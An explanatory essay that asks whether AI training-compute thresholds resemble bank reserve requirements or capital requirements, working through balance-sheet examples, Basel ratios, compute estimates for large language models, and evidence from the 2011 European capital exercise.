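# Do compute thresholds limit AI developers? A comparison with reserve and capital requirements for banks

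## Reserves, capital and compute thresholds: what each one is

Some rules for advanced AI place legal duties on developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Banks have long faced rules on the reserves they keep and the capital that funds them, and some economists hold that only the capital rule limits how much banks lend. Do compute rules, like the reserve rule on this view, fail to target what actually limits AI developers, and would obligations modeled on the capital rule restrain developers where compute rules do not?

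### One loan of 100

One side of a bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns, its assets, and the other lists where the funds came from. Most of the funds are debts, mainly customers' deposits, and the rest is the owners' stake. The two sides always have the same total. For example, a hypothetical Bank A has assets of 1,000: 100 in reserves (money that banks hold at the central bank and use to pay one another), 200 in government bonds and 700 in loans to companies. Deposits fund 920 of this and the owners fund the other 80.

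When Bank A lends a company 100, it records the loan as a new asset and credits 100 to the company's account. That credit is a deposit, which the bank owes to the company, so both sides of the bank's balance sheet grow by 100 at the same moment. The bank does not need to find a saver with 100 to spare. Since people pay for things with deposits, the bank has created money. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money creation in the modern economy*, an article for the Bank of England's bulletin, put deposits at 97% of the money held by British households and companies. When the company repays its loan, the deposit it pays with disappears.

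The company pays the 100 to a supplier who banks at Bank B. Bank A deletes the company's deposit, Bank B credits the supplier, and Bank A settles by transferring 100 of reserves to Bank B. (If the supplier had banked with Bank A, the deposit would only have changed hands, and no reserves would have moved.) Bank A now has no reserves, and Bank B has 100 more. CORE Econ's *Money creation in a modern economy*, a textbook chapter that follows a similar loan through two banks, describes the usual remedy, which is for the first bank to borrow reserves from the second at an interest rate very close to the one the central bank sets. Bank A could also compete for new deposits, which bring reserves with them. Both options cost money, which reduces the profit on the loan, as McLeay and colleagues point out.

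Some time later, borrowers default on 10 of Bank A's loans, and the bank recovers nothing. The whole story looks like this:

| Bank A | Start | Loan made | Supplier paid | Reserves borrowed | 10 of loans lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Government bonds | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Company loans | 700 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 790 |
| **Total assets** | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,090 |
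| Deposits | 920 | 1,020 | 920 | 920 | 920 |
| Owed to Bank B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Capital | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Reserves ÷ deposits | 10.9% | 9.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Capital ratio | 11.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Leverage ratio | 8.0% | 7.3% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 6.4% |

Capital is the owners' 80. It is a source of funds, on the same side of the balance sheet as deposits. The loan and the payment don't change it, but the default does. Bank A's loans are now worth 10 less and its debts are unchanged, so the owners bear the entire loss and capital falls to 70. If the bank had lost more than 80, it would have been insolvent, meaning that it owed more than it owned.

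Borrowing brought reserves back to their starting level of 10.9% of deposits, but it did not raise the capital ratio, which had fallen when Bank A made the loan.

### The bank ratios, in arithmetic

A **reserve requirement** obliges a bank to hold reserves equal to a set share of its customers' deposits. A **risk weight** is the percentage by which an asset is multiplied to reflect its riskiness. The **capital ratio** is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, and the **leverage ratio** is capital divided by total exposures, with no risk weights. (Exposures include some commitments that are not on the balance sheet; Bank A has none.) For Bank A after it has borrowed reserves, and with an invented reserve requirement of 10%:

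- Required reserves = 10% × 920 = 92
- Risk-weighted assets = (0% × 100) + (0% × 200) + (100% × 800) = 800
- Capital ratio = 80 ÷ 800 = 10%
- Leverage ratio = 80 ÷ 1,100 = 7.3%

Bank A's 100 of reserves satisfies the requirement, but Bank B has 100 of new deposits and so needs 10 more in reserves than before. Banks cannot create reserves by lending them to each other, so the extra 10 has to come from a bank's spare reserves or from the central bank. McLeay and colleagues report that the Bank of England normally supplies reserves on demand, and that in 2014 it imposed no formal reserve requirement.

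The weights in the example come from the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international standard agreed by bank supervisors. It gives top-rated governments and their central banks a weight of 0%, and companies without a credit rating a weight of 100%. An ordinary home mortgage gets between 20% and 70%, depending on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Some shares in unlisted companies get 400%.

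Under the same standard, the Basel Committee requires total capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%, which makes 10.5% for a bank like Bank A, whose capital is all shareholders' equity. Bank A's new loan took it from above 10.5% into the buffer, still above the 8% minimum. To get back to 10.5%, it can increase the top of the fraction by raising 4 of new capital from shareholders, or reduce the bottom by shedding about 38 of company loans, nearly ten times as much.

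Risk weights also influence what a bank lends for. At the 8% minimum, a bank needs 8 of capital to lend 100 to an unrated company. If it lends the same 100 as a mortgage for three-quarters of a house's value, the risk weight is 30% and it needs 2.4. Government bonds with a weight of 0% require no capital, so under risk weights alone a bank could in principle buy an unlimited amount. The leverage ratio prevents this by requiring capital against total assets, regardless of their risk. *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig, 2024) gives the international minimum as 3%, which raises the capital needed for the mortgage from 2.4 to 3. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the United States Congress, describes leverage requirements that exceed risk-weighted ones as an increasingly frequent issue.

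### Why capital is not money held in reserve

Reserves are an asset that a bank holds, whereas capital is a way of paying for assets, and the bank has already spent it on loans and bonds. It is therefore misleading to say that a bank "holds" capital. Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against this usage in *Bank capital and liquidity*, another Bank of England article, but it is hard to avoid. The Bank of England's *How is money created?* (2019), written for the general public, says that banks must "hold a certain amount of financial resources, called capital".

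Cash helps a bank pay depositors who want their money today, while capital absorbs losses. Admati and Hellwig, who have argued for years that banks should have far more capital, illustrate the difference with two versions of one bank. The first has $97 billion of deposits, $3 billion of capital and $15 billion in cash. After losing $4 billion on its loans, it has $96 billion of assets against $97 billion of debts, so it is insolvent even though it still has all its cash. The second has $85 billion of deposits and $15 billion of capital. After the same loss, it still has $11 billion of capital.

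The mistake also appears in political arguments. In 2010 the British Bankers' Association warned that new rules would require £700 billion more capital and so reduce lending by the same amount. Admati and Hellwig answer that this would be right if the money had to sit in accounts at the Bank of England. But banks could have raised the £700 billion by issuing shares, and then lent it. Much of the dispute over capital is about a separate question, whether shareholders would have provided the money on acceptable terms.

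The distinction between reserves and capital determines what a "capital" rule could mean for AI developers. Admati and Hellwig note that healthy companies outside finance rarely have less than 25% equity, and that many borrow little or nothing. A developer funded mainly by its shareholders would therefore already pass a bank's leverage test and would not have to do anything more. A **capital-style obligation** for AI has to be a duty to hold funds, permits or safeguards that grow with the assessed risk of the developer's models. If the duty is to set money aside, it will be more like a reserve than bank capital, even if its designers call it capital.

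### Training compute

The AI models these rules address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it works through data. **Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that this takes. It is like the distance a car has driven, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a figure of about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations for one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, running for a week at its rated speed.

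For language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from counting. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The return pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, so it adds 4. (Some models use only a part of their parameters for any one token, and then only that part counts.)

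Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At their rated speed, 20,000 A100 chips would take about ten weeks to do this, or 200,000 chip-weeks. This estimate only shows the scale, because Meta used newer chips and no chip sustains its rated speed through a whole run.

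The shortcut covers the main training run. Developers then train the model further, to make it follow instructions or reason at length, and a rule can count that work or leave it out. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Those figures date from 2024. Developers have since put much more compute into this later stage, which weakens the case for leaving it out.

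### Thresholds, caps and chip supply

Discussions of "compute limits" often run together three policies that do quite different things.

A **compute threshold** is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that much. A developer that exceeds a threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model or protect it against theft, but the threshold itself does not stop it from continuing. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. They call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and a cruder one for its risks, and they advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

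A **compute cap** is an amount of training compute that a developer may not exceed, or may exceed only with permission. With a cap at 10²⁵ operations, Meta would have had to stop about a quarter of the way through its training run or ask for permission to continue.

A restriction on the supply of chips, such as an export control, limits a developer's access to hardware but doesn't cap the size of a training run. A developer with only 1,000 A100s can train as large a model as it likes, but at rated speed it needs about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. The restriction affects how fast the developer can train and how much training costs. How far it holds the developer back depends on how long the developer can wait and whether it can rent chips from somebody else.

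None of the three closely resembles a reserve requirement. A reserve requirement grows with the bank's deposits, so in the example each additional 100 of deposits requires 10 more of reserves. A compute threshold triggers its duties once, and further computation doesn't add to them. It can restrain a developer only through the cost of those duties, or because the developer stays below the threshold to avoid them. A limit on chips is more like a central bank rationing reserves, which is a different policy from requiring banks to hold them.

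### What "binding" means

A limit on a quantity is a **binding constraint** if loosening it, and changing nothing else, would let the quantity grow.

With 80 of capital and a required ratio of 10.5%, Bank A can carry at most 762 of company loans. Cutting the requirement to 8% raises that limit to 1,000. If Bank A has been turning away borrowers it wanted to serve, it will then lend more, which shows that the capital rule was binding. The rule was not binding if lending stays the same because no company wants to borrow on Bank A's terms. CORE Econ lists demand for loans alongside capital and reserve requirements among the limits on lending, and McLeay and colleagues treat the central bank's interest rate as the ultimate limit, largely because it governs that demand.

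Some cases complicate the test. A rule may bind one bank but not another, or bind in a boom but not in a downturn. Two rules may also bind at once, so that loosening only one changes little. For example, a bank that holds mostly mortgages with low risk weights could gain nothing from easier risk weights if the leverage ratio stayed the same. A rule can also make an activity more expensive without capping it, as a tax does. Loosening such a rule yields some growth but perhaps not much, so the size of the response matters as well as its direction.

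For banks, the quantity being limited is lending. For AI developers, a rule might limit the compute they use, the capability of the models they build or the harm those models could do. Any claim that a rule limits developers needs to specify which of these it means, because one can change without the others. For example, a developer that gets the same capability from half the compute can comply with a compute cap and still build a model as capable as those the cap was meant to prevent.

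There are two claims to test. The first is that the capital banks must hold against risky assets limits their lending, and so the creation of money, while reserve requirements do not. Circuitist economists, who start from banks creating money when they lend to firms, are among those who make this claim, and it is also the title of a Heteconomist blog post, *Banks are Capital Constrained, Not Reserve Constrained*. The second is that rules based on training compute likewise do not act on whatever really limits AI developers, and that capital-style obligations would restrain developers where compute rules do not. The two parts of the second claim need separate evidence, because even if compute rules do not act on the real limit, capital-style obligations could fail to do so too.

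## Models of what limits bank lending

The claim that capital, rather than reserves, limits lending rests on comparing two fractions: reserves divided by the required reserve ratio, and capital divided by the required capital ratio. Both are correct as arithmetic, but whether reserves or capital limits lending depends on how easily banks can get more of each.

### The textbook multiplier

Suppose the central bank buys a bond for 10 from a bank's customer. The customer gets a deposit of 10, and the bank gets 10 in reserves. If banks must hold reserves equal to 10% of deposits, then in the textbook story this bank keeps 1 and lends 9. The borrower spends the 9, the seller deposits it at a second bank, and that bank keeps 0.9 and lends 8.1. Each round is 90% of the size of the one before, so the deposits add up to 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. In general:

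Deposits = reserves ÷ required reserve ratio

Economists call the ratio of deposits to reserves, here 10, the money multiplier. If the formula described how banks behave, a central bank could set the amount of lending by deciding how many reserves to create.

For that to work, the central bank would have to create reserves of 10 and then refuse to create more. A central bank that targets an interest rate cannot do this. If banks lend another 50, deposits rise to 150 and required reserves to 15. Banks short of reserves would bid for them in the overnight market and, with the total fixed at 10, push the overnight rate above target. To hold the rate at its target, the central bank supplies the missing 5. The Bank of England paper that Heteconomist quotes therefore calls the quantity of reserves "a consequence, not a cause, of lending and money creation". Lavoie (2022) makes the same point in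 the textbook chapter *Credit, money and central banks* by calling the reserve ratio a divisor, meaning that banks lend first and the ratio determines how many reserves they then need. He adds that Canada has had no reserve requirement since 1994 and the United States none since March 2020. With a ratio of zero, the formula puts no limit on deposits, so something else must limit lending in those countries.

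A reserve requirement can still cost banks money. If the central bank's rate is 4% and reserves earn no interest, holding 10 of reserves behind every 100 of deposits costs a bank about 0.4 a year, which it will try to recover from borrowers. If the central bank pays interest on reserves at close to its own rate, the cost nearly disappears. Heteconomist accepts that the cost of reserves affects whether a loan is profitable, and denies only that a shortage of reserves would prevent the loan. The argument also depends on central banks targeting an interest rate, and one that stopped doing so could make reserves scarce again.

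### The capital ceiling

For a bank with one kind of loan, rearranging the capital ratio gives the most that it can lend:

Loans = capital ÷ (required ratio × risk weight)

The limit from the leverage ratio is capital ÷ required leverage ratio. Take a bank with capital of 10, a required capital ratio of 10% and a required leverage ratio of 3%, and ignore its other assets:

| Kind of loan | Risk weight | Limit from the capital ratio | Limit from the leverage ratio | Most it can lend |
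|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 100% | 100 | 333 | 100 |
| Mortgages | 35% | 286 | 333 | 286 |
| Very safe mortgages | 20% | 500 | 333 | 333 |

The two limits are equal at a risk weight of 30%, which is the leverage ratio divided by the capital ratio (3% ÷ 10%). Below that weight, the leverage ratio is the stricter limit.

The capital limit has the same form as the textbook multiplier, but no institution normally supplies capital on demand at a set price, as the central bank does with reserves. To raise capital, a bank has to keep some of its profits or persuade investors to buy shares.

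The difference between reserve and capital limits is clearest when all banks expand together. Keynes wrote that banks can create any amount of money provided they "move forward in step". If Bank A and Bank B each lend 100, and each borrower pays a customer of the other bank, the two payments cancel and neither bank loses reserves. But each bank now has 100 more in loans and the same capital, so its capital ratio has fallen.

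### When several rules apply at once

Real banks face several rules together, and the tightest one sets the limit. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The versatility of money multiplier under Basel III regulations*, work out a separate multiplier for each of the main rules in Basel III, the international standard that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Their bank has only reserves and loans on one side of its balance sheet and only deposits and capital on the other. Since the two sides are equal, deposits = reserves + loans − capital, and each rule implies a maximum:

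- Reserve requirement: deposits = reserves ÷ required reserve ratio
- Capital ratio: deposits = reserves + capital ÷ (required ratio × risk weight) − capital
- Leverage ratio: deposits = capital ÷ required leverage ratio − capital

The next table applies these formulas to four invented banks. Each has capital of 10 and must meet a 10% reserve requirement, a 10% capital ratio and a 3% leverage ratio.

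| Reserves | Risk weight of loans | Reserve limit | Capital limit | Leverage limit | Tightest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 200 | 110 | 323 | Capital ratio |
| 5 | 100% | 50 | 95 | 323 | Reserve requirement |
| 20 | 35% | 200 | 296 | 323 | Reserve requirement |
| 40 | 20% | 400 | 530 | 323 | Leverage ratio |

So the capital ratio is not always the binding rule, even in a simple model. In an earlier paper, *The impact of Basel III on money creation*, Xiong and Wang (2018) also found that the binding rule varies with the state of the economy and the bank's balance sheet. But the two rows in which the reserve requirement binds depend on Xiong and colleagues' simplifying assumption that reserves are fixed, though they also say that banks can lend first and borrow the reserves afterwards. If the central bank supplies reserves on demand, the capital ratio, as the next tightest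 rule, limits lending in both rows.

The formulas also apply when a central bank adds reserves that banks did not ask for. If the first bank's reserves double from 20 to 40, its maximum deposits rise only from 110 to 130, and its multiplier falls from 5.5 to 3.25. Xiong and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why deposits did not grow in proportion to reserves after 2008, when central banks in the United States and Europe created large amounts of reserves to buy bonds.

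Basel III also includes a liquidity coverage ratio, which works rather like a reserve requirement. It requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets (ones it can quickly turn into cash) to cover the withdrawals it would expect in 30 days of stress. In a model where reserves are the only liquid asset, a bank that expects to lose 5% of its deposits and receive no cash during that period must hold reserves equal to 5% of deposits. Real banks can also use government bonds to comply.

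*Tractable bank capital structure* (Bayraktar, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) compares a liquidity rule of this kind with a solvency rule that requires capital of at least 4.5% of risky assets. In its model, a bank chooses how much to put into a risky asset, when to pay dividends and when to sell new shares at a cost. The solvency rule is tighter when the bank's capital is below about 14% of its total assets, and the liquidity rule is tighter above that level. With neither rule, the bank is worth 1.404 to its shareholders. The solvency rule alone reduces this value by 0.017, and the liquidity rule alone reduces it by 0.482.

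This result is weaker evidence that liquidity matters more than capital than it seems, because the modeled bank is unusual. Where the two rules cross, the bank can borrow at the safe interest rate to hold risky assets worth about 3.2 times its total assets. Bayraktar and colleagues treat that version as a mathematical benchmark. In the version they consider closer to banking, risky assets cannot exceed total assets. There the liquidity rule never binds and costs nothing, while the solvency rule costs shareholders about 4% of the bank's value.

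The solvency rule also does the most to prevent distress (capital of about 2% of assets). In the same version of the model, raising the requirement from 4.5% to 12% increases the bank's chance of avoiding distress for five years from 2% to 86%, and lowers shareholder value by 15%. Bayraktar and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, without fitting them to real banks, and they measure shareholder value and survival rather than lending. The model is therefore better evidence about how the rules interact than about how much either one restricts credit.

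### An economy that grows at the ceiling

Li (2022), in *The macroeconomic effects of Basel III regulations*, adds the capital ceiling to a circuit-theory model of a whole economy. Households work and consume, and firms pay for investment out of retained profits and bank loans. Banks hold no reserves and pay no dividends, so their capital grows by the difference between the interest they receive and pay. Li also assumes that "banks lend up to capacity".

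In the long run everything in the model grows at the same rate, and combining the equations for bank profits, bank balance sheets and the capital rule gives that rate:

Growth = deposit rate + (loan rate − deposit rate) ÷ (required ratio × risk weight)

With a deposit rate of 2%, a loan rate of 2.3%, a required ratio of 10% and a risk weight of 100%, growth is 2% + 3% = 5%. Raising the required ratio to 12% reduces growth to 4.5%. The gap between the deposit and loan rates can be this small because the model's banks have no staff costs or loan defaults.

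The 5% comes from the interest the bank keeps. A bank with 100 of loans, 90 of deposits and 10 of capital receives 2.3 in interest and pays 1.8. It adds the remaining 0.5 to its capital, which therefore grows by 5%. Loans grow by 5% because capital does, and the economy grows with them.

How much firms want to invest affects only their debts, not this growth rate. In the long run, the ratio of firms' loans to their physical capital equals their underlying desire to invest divided by the growth rate. If that desire is 2.5% of physical capital a year, the debt ratio is 50% when growth is 5% and about 56% when growth is 4.5%. Li concludes that stricter capital rules make banks safer but leave firms with more debt relative to what they own.

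Li derives these results by assuming that capital is the binding constraint, so they are not evidence that it is. If firms wanted to borrow less than the ceiling allows, banks would lend below it and the growth formula would no longer hold.

### What circuitists say

Li's model replaces the reserve multiplier with one based on capital ratios. Popular summaries often say that circuit theory in general does this, but its main theorists emphasize other ideas.

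The Italian economist Augusto Graziani gave the theory its best-known form. The central point of Graziani (2003), *The creation of bank money*, is that loans create deposits. He is less clear about what limits this process. sovereignmoney.site's *Circuitism*, a critical account, quotes a passage in which he makes the credit potential of banks depend on the monetary base (cash plus reserves) and the reserve ratio, as in the textbook multiplier. Elsewhere, according to the same account, he endorses Keynes's remark about banks moving in step, which implies that reserves don't limit lending when all banks expand together. Neither passage mentions capital.

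Later descriptions of the theory start with demand from borrowers. Fontana and colleagues (2017) list the main tenets of Graziani's theory, and the first is that banks create loans in response to creditworthy demand from firms. They cite Louis-Philippe Rochon's 1999 book, among other works, for a detailed discussion. Botta, Caverzasi and Tori describe the theory similarly. Parguez and Seccareccia's *A Credit Theory of Money* (1999) aims to present the theory's essential features. Its abstract does not mention capital ratios, although an abstract is weak evidence of what a theory leaves out.

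Lavoie, who counts the circuitists as a branch of post-Keynesian economics, writes that the main limit on lending is the amount that banks can lend to creditworthy borrowers. That amount depends on how much borrowers want, how much collateral they can offer, and how willing banks are to judge them creditworthy. He credits the capital multiplier to other writers, including Sheila Dow, Edward Nell, and Descamps and Soichot. He also quotes Claudio Borio and Piti Disyatat, who called minimum capital requirements "the main exogenous constraint on the expansion of credit". The view that capital requirements limit lending therefore has supporters among post-Keynesians and beyond, but calling it the circuitist view is misleading.

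The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the bank decides who is creditworthy. A bank with little capital can survive fewer defaults, so it has reason to turn away borrowers it would once have accepted. Lavoie himself suggests that a bank's own funds, rather than its reserves or safe assets, may play a key role in how freely it lends. An observer might not be able to tell whether such a bank refused a loan because of the borrower or because of its own lack of capital.

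### Profits, solvency and savers

Other economists start from the idea that a bank lends until the interest on one more loan, after expected losses, no longer covers the cost of funding it. James Tobin took this view in 1963, arguing that banks face the same constraints as other financial firms. The Bank of England's 2014 article fits this view because it stresses the central bank's interest rate. A higher rate makes funding more expensive for banks and loans more expensive for their customers, so lending falls even if banks have plenty of capital.

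The public also has some control over how much money remains in existence. Suppose a company borrows 100 and pays a supplier who has an overdraft of 100 at the same bank. The payment clears the overdraft, so the new loan replaces the old one and total loans and deposits return to their original levels. Lavoie uses a case like this to explain the reflux principle, the idea that people use money they do not want to hold to repay banks.

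Zoltan Jakab and Michael Kumhof, economists who wrote for the Bank of England, add solvency to profitability as a limit on lending. In their 2015 paper, as quoted by Heteconomist, they say that banks are "mainly constrained by profitability and solvency considerations". Capital affects both, because needing it also makes lending more expensive. A later version, *Banks are not intermediaries of loanable funds* (2018), compares models in which banks collect savings and lend them out with models in which banks fund loans by creating deposits. Lending changes more and faster in the second kind, because a bank can record a loan and a deposit at once, whereas people build up savings slowly.

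Defenders of the older view reply that passing on savings is what banks do. The dispute is at least a century old. In 1921 the British economist Edwin Cannan was already defending the doctrine that banks lend their own capital plus what their customers have lent to them. *Money creation propagating confusion* (2014), a blog post replying to the Bank of England article, objects to the article's list of "misconceptions". It argues that calling a bank an intermediary is a useful way to begin, because a bank borrows from one set of people and lends to another.

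Much of this disagreement is about timing. Bank A doesn't need a saver when it lends 100. Once the borrower has spent the money, someone has to be willing to hold the deposit, or Bank A has to find other funding. A person who holds a deposit of 100 instead of spending it is, knowingly or not, lending to the bank.

A capital rule can restrict lending whether banks need savers' money to lend or create deposits themselves, because either kind of bank can run short of capital before it reaches any other limit. Evidence that capital requirements reduce lending would therefore not prove that banks create money, nor would evidence that they create money prove that capital is what limits their lending.

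### Capital grows too

The ceiling of 100 in the earlier example assumed that capital stays at 10. A profitable bank can raise it every year:

Growth of capital = return on equity × share of profits retained

If the bank earns 12% a year on its capital and pays out half of that as dividends, its capital grows by 6% in the first year, from 10 to 10.6, and its ceiling on business loans rises from 100 to 106. After five years the ceiling is about 134. If customers' demand for loans starts at 100 and grows by 4% a year, it reaches only about 122 in that time. A bank that began at its ceiling is then lending well below it, so the capital requirement no longer limits its lending, even though the rule has not changed.

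If demand grows by 10% a year instead, the ceiling limits lending at first, but the bank can respond by keeping 83% of its profits (10 ÷ 12) rather than half. It would have to sell new shares or turn borrowers away only if demand grew faster than 12% a year. Whether the capital rule restrains a boom therefore depends partly on how much of the profits shareholders insist on receiving as dividends.

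Lavoie raises this point among several objections to the capital multiplier. He writes that solvent and profitable banks retain earnings and should have no trouble persuading people to exchange deposits for new bank shares. He also thinks regulators set the ratios to bind only the riskiest banks, and notes that banks have some freedom in how they assess risk. He adds that a bank can lend investors the money to buy its new shares, but this objection is weaker because the Basel standard does not count shares as capital if the bank funded their purchase. He ends with an empirical study by Panagopoulos and Spiliotis, who concluded that "loans cause equity", the reverse of what the multiplier implies.

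Xiong and Wang assume that banks cannot readily adjust their capital, especially within a short period or when many banks need to do so at once. A single bank can sell shares more easily than the whole industry can after a crash, when every bank is trying to raise money and investors doubt them all. A capital ceiling may therefore describe the limit on lending fairly well in one bad year but poorly over a decade.

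The difference is clear when a bank loses money. If the bank with 100 of business loans loses 3 of them, its capital falls from 10 to 7 and its lending limit from 100 to 70, but it still has 97 of loans. If its capital grew at 6% a year, it would take about six years to return to 10. If the bank kept all its profits and still earned 12%, it would take just over three years, but it is unlikely to earn that much just after a crash. Lavoie accepts that if all banks suffer large losses and private investors will not buy their shares, only the government or the central bank can supply the capital.

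In this simple model the capital rule is loose in a boom, when banks take on the loans that later go bad, and tight in the slump that follows. Basel III includes an extra buffer meant to correct for this. National authorities can set it at up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when credit is growing too fast. In the example with 4% growth in demand, raising the required ratio from 10% to 12.5% after five years would lower the ceiling on lending from 134 to 107, below the 122 that customers want to borrow.

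Banks also tend to keep more capital than the rules require, since falling short is costly. In the version of Bayraktar and colleagues' model with limited risky assets, a bank facing a 4.5% requirement pays no dividends until its capital is above about 8% of its assets, and a bank facing a 12% requirement waits until its capital is about 14%. The bank is usually above the minimum in both cases, but the requirement still affects how much capital it keeps. Checking whether banks are at their legal minimum is therefore a poor test of whether the rule affects them.

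### Capital as a price

A bank that can raise more capital may still not want to, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors. Suppose depositors receive 3% and shareholders expect 11%. Funding a loan of 100 entirely with deposits would cost 3.0 a year. Under a 10% capital ratio, the bank funds it with 90 of deposits and 10 of capital, which costs 2.7 + 1.1 = 3.8. The requirement has added 0.8 percentage points to the cost of the loan. In general:

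Added cost = required ratio × risk weight × (cost of equity − cost of deposits)

For a mortgage with a 35% risk weight, the added cost is 0.28 points. A bank can pass this on to borrowers through the gap between its loan and deposit rates. According to Lavoie, banks set that gap to cover their running costs and expected defaults and to earn a target return on the owners' capital.

The 8-point gap in the example may change when the requirement does. With more capital behind the same loans, each share carries less risk, so shareholders should accept a lower return. Admati and Hellwig rely on this in arguing for much higher requirements. If doubling the required ratio to 20% halved the gap to 4 points, the added cost would still be 0.8 points. Banks usually reply that the gap falls by less than this, and that they lose a tax advantage because companies can generally deduct interest, but not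 dividends, from taxable profits.

Treating capital as a ceiling on lending predicts a much larger cut in loans than treating it as a price. Suppose a regulator raises the required ratio on business loans from 10% to 12%. If the bank is at its ceiling and cannot raise its capital above 10, its loans must fall from 100 to 83, a cut of 17%. If it can raise the extra capital at the same cost as before, the change adds only 0.16 percentage points to the interest rate. If borrowers then reduce their demand by, say, 5% for each point, lending would fall by 0.8%. A bank that has just made heavy losses and cannot sell shares is close to the ceiling case, while a profitable bank with several years to comply is close to the price case.

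## What happened to lending when requirements changed

On the illustrative numbers used above, raising the required capital ratio from 10% to 11% cuts lending by 9% if capital is a ceiling on lending, and by about 0.4% if the requirement only adds to the cost of lending. Economists have tried to find out which is closer to the truth by studying cases where a regulator raised requirements for some banks and not others. There are several such cases for capital requirements but fewer for reserve requirements, because central banks usually change the reserve ratio for every bank on the same day.

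### Two lenders to the same company

A fall in lending after a regulator raises requirements may not be caused by the change, because regulators often tighten rules after a crisis, when companies want to borrow less anyway. Researchers usually address this by comparing loans to the same company from two banks, only one of which faces the higher requirement. The company's prospects are the same for both banks, so if their lending to it diverges, the requirement is the likely cause.

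That gap can be the same whether or not the company has lost credit. Suppose the company owes 100 to each bank. If Bank A cuts its loan to 96 and Bank B does nothing, the company has lost 4. If Bank A cuts its loan to 98 and Bank B raises its own to 102, the company has lost nothing. In both cases Bank A's lending has fallen by about 4% relative to Bank B's. Researchers can tell the cases apart only by looking at the company's total borrowing, where the evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing different companies.

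*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) gives three conditions for a capital requirement to control total credit. Shareholders' money must cost banks more than debt does, the requirement must affect how much capital banks choose to have, and other lenders must not fully replace the loans that the affected banks cut. The studies below differ mostly on the third condition.

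### The European exercise of 2011

On 26 October 2011, during the euro crisis, the European Banking Authority (EBA) told 61 banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9%, up from the earlier requirement of 5%, by the end of June 2012. Within each country, the EBA picked the largest banks until it had covered half of the national banking sector, so it included some fairly small banks in small countries and left out banks of the same size elsewhere. The banks it left out make a natural comparison group.

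Mosk (2018), in *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, summarizes a study he wrote with Reint Gropp, Steven Ongena and Carlo Wix on the exercise. The chosen banks raised their core capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison group by reducing their risk-weighted assets, mainly loans to companies and retail customers. They also increased their core capital by 19%, but the banks outside the exercise increased theirs by just as much.

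This helps explain why the regulator saw the same events differently. According to GlobalCapital's *EBA claims win as banks hit ratios without cuts*, the EBA said that more than half of the €94.4 billion banks had found came from fresh capital, and that cuts in lending were minimal. The first claim can be true even if the exercise produced no extra equity, since the banks might have raised the money anyway. The second is harder to reconcile with data on syndicated loans (large loans that several banks share). Mosk and his coauthors compared lenders to the same company and found that the banks in the exercise cut their supply of these loans by 17 percentage points relative to the others.

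To meet a higher capital requirement, a bank needs far less new equity than it would have to shed in assets. But existing shareholders have reason to resist raising equity, because they must share future profits with the new shareholders and part of the benefit goes to the bank's creditors, whose claims become safer. Economists call this debt overhang. It should matter most at banks with a lot of subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts, and those banks were more likely to shrink their assets.

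Mosk therefore suggests that regulators should demand an amount of new capital rather than a ratio, as the United States did in its 2009 stress test. A bank told to raise €1 billion can't comply by lending less. Any obligation in the form of a ratio can be met by reducing the denominator, which is a weakness or a strength depending on what the regulator wants. If a capital-style obligation on an AI developer grew with the assessed risk of its models, the developer could comply by finding more money or by reducing the risk. Bank regulators in 2011 wanted banks to raise more capital, but an AI regulator might well prefer that the developer reduce the risk.

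Companies didn't find enough credit elsewhere. Among those that had depended more on banks in the exercise, growth was lower than at other companies by 4 percentage points for assets, 6 for investment and 5 for sales. The effect came from unlisted companies, which have fewer other ways to raise money. *Did the EBA capital exercise cause a credit crunch* (Mésonnier and Monks, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion from the monthly balance sheets of euro area banks. Where a banking group had to raise its capital ratio by one percentage point, its banks' annualized loan growth over nine months was about 1.2 percentage points lower. At the country level, banks that did not have to recapitalize did not fill the gap.

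The 17-point effect is much larger than the 1.2-point effect, even allowing for the size of the change in requirements. The 17-point figure covers only syndicated loans, which a bank can easily stop joining, whereas its total stock of loans includes many that it made years ago and cannot call in. The larger figure is good evidence that banks responded to the requirement, but it does not measure the fall in all lending.

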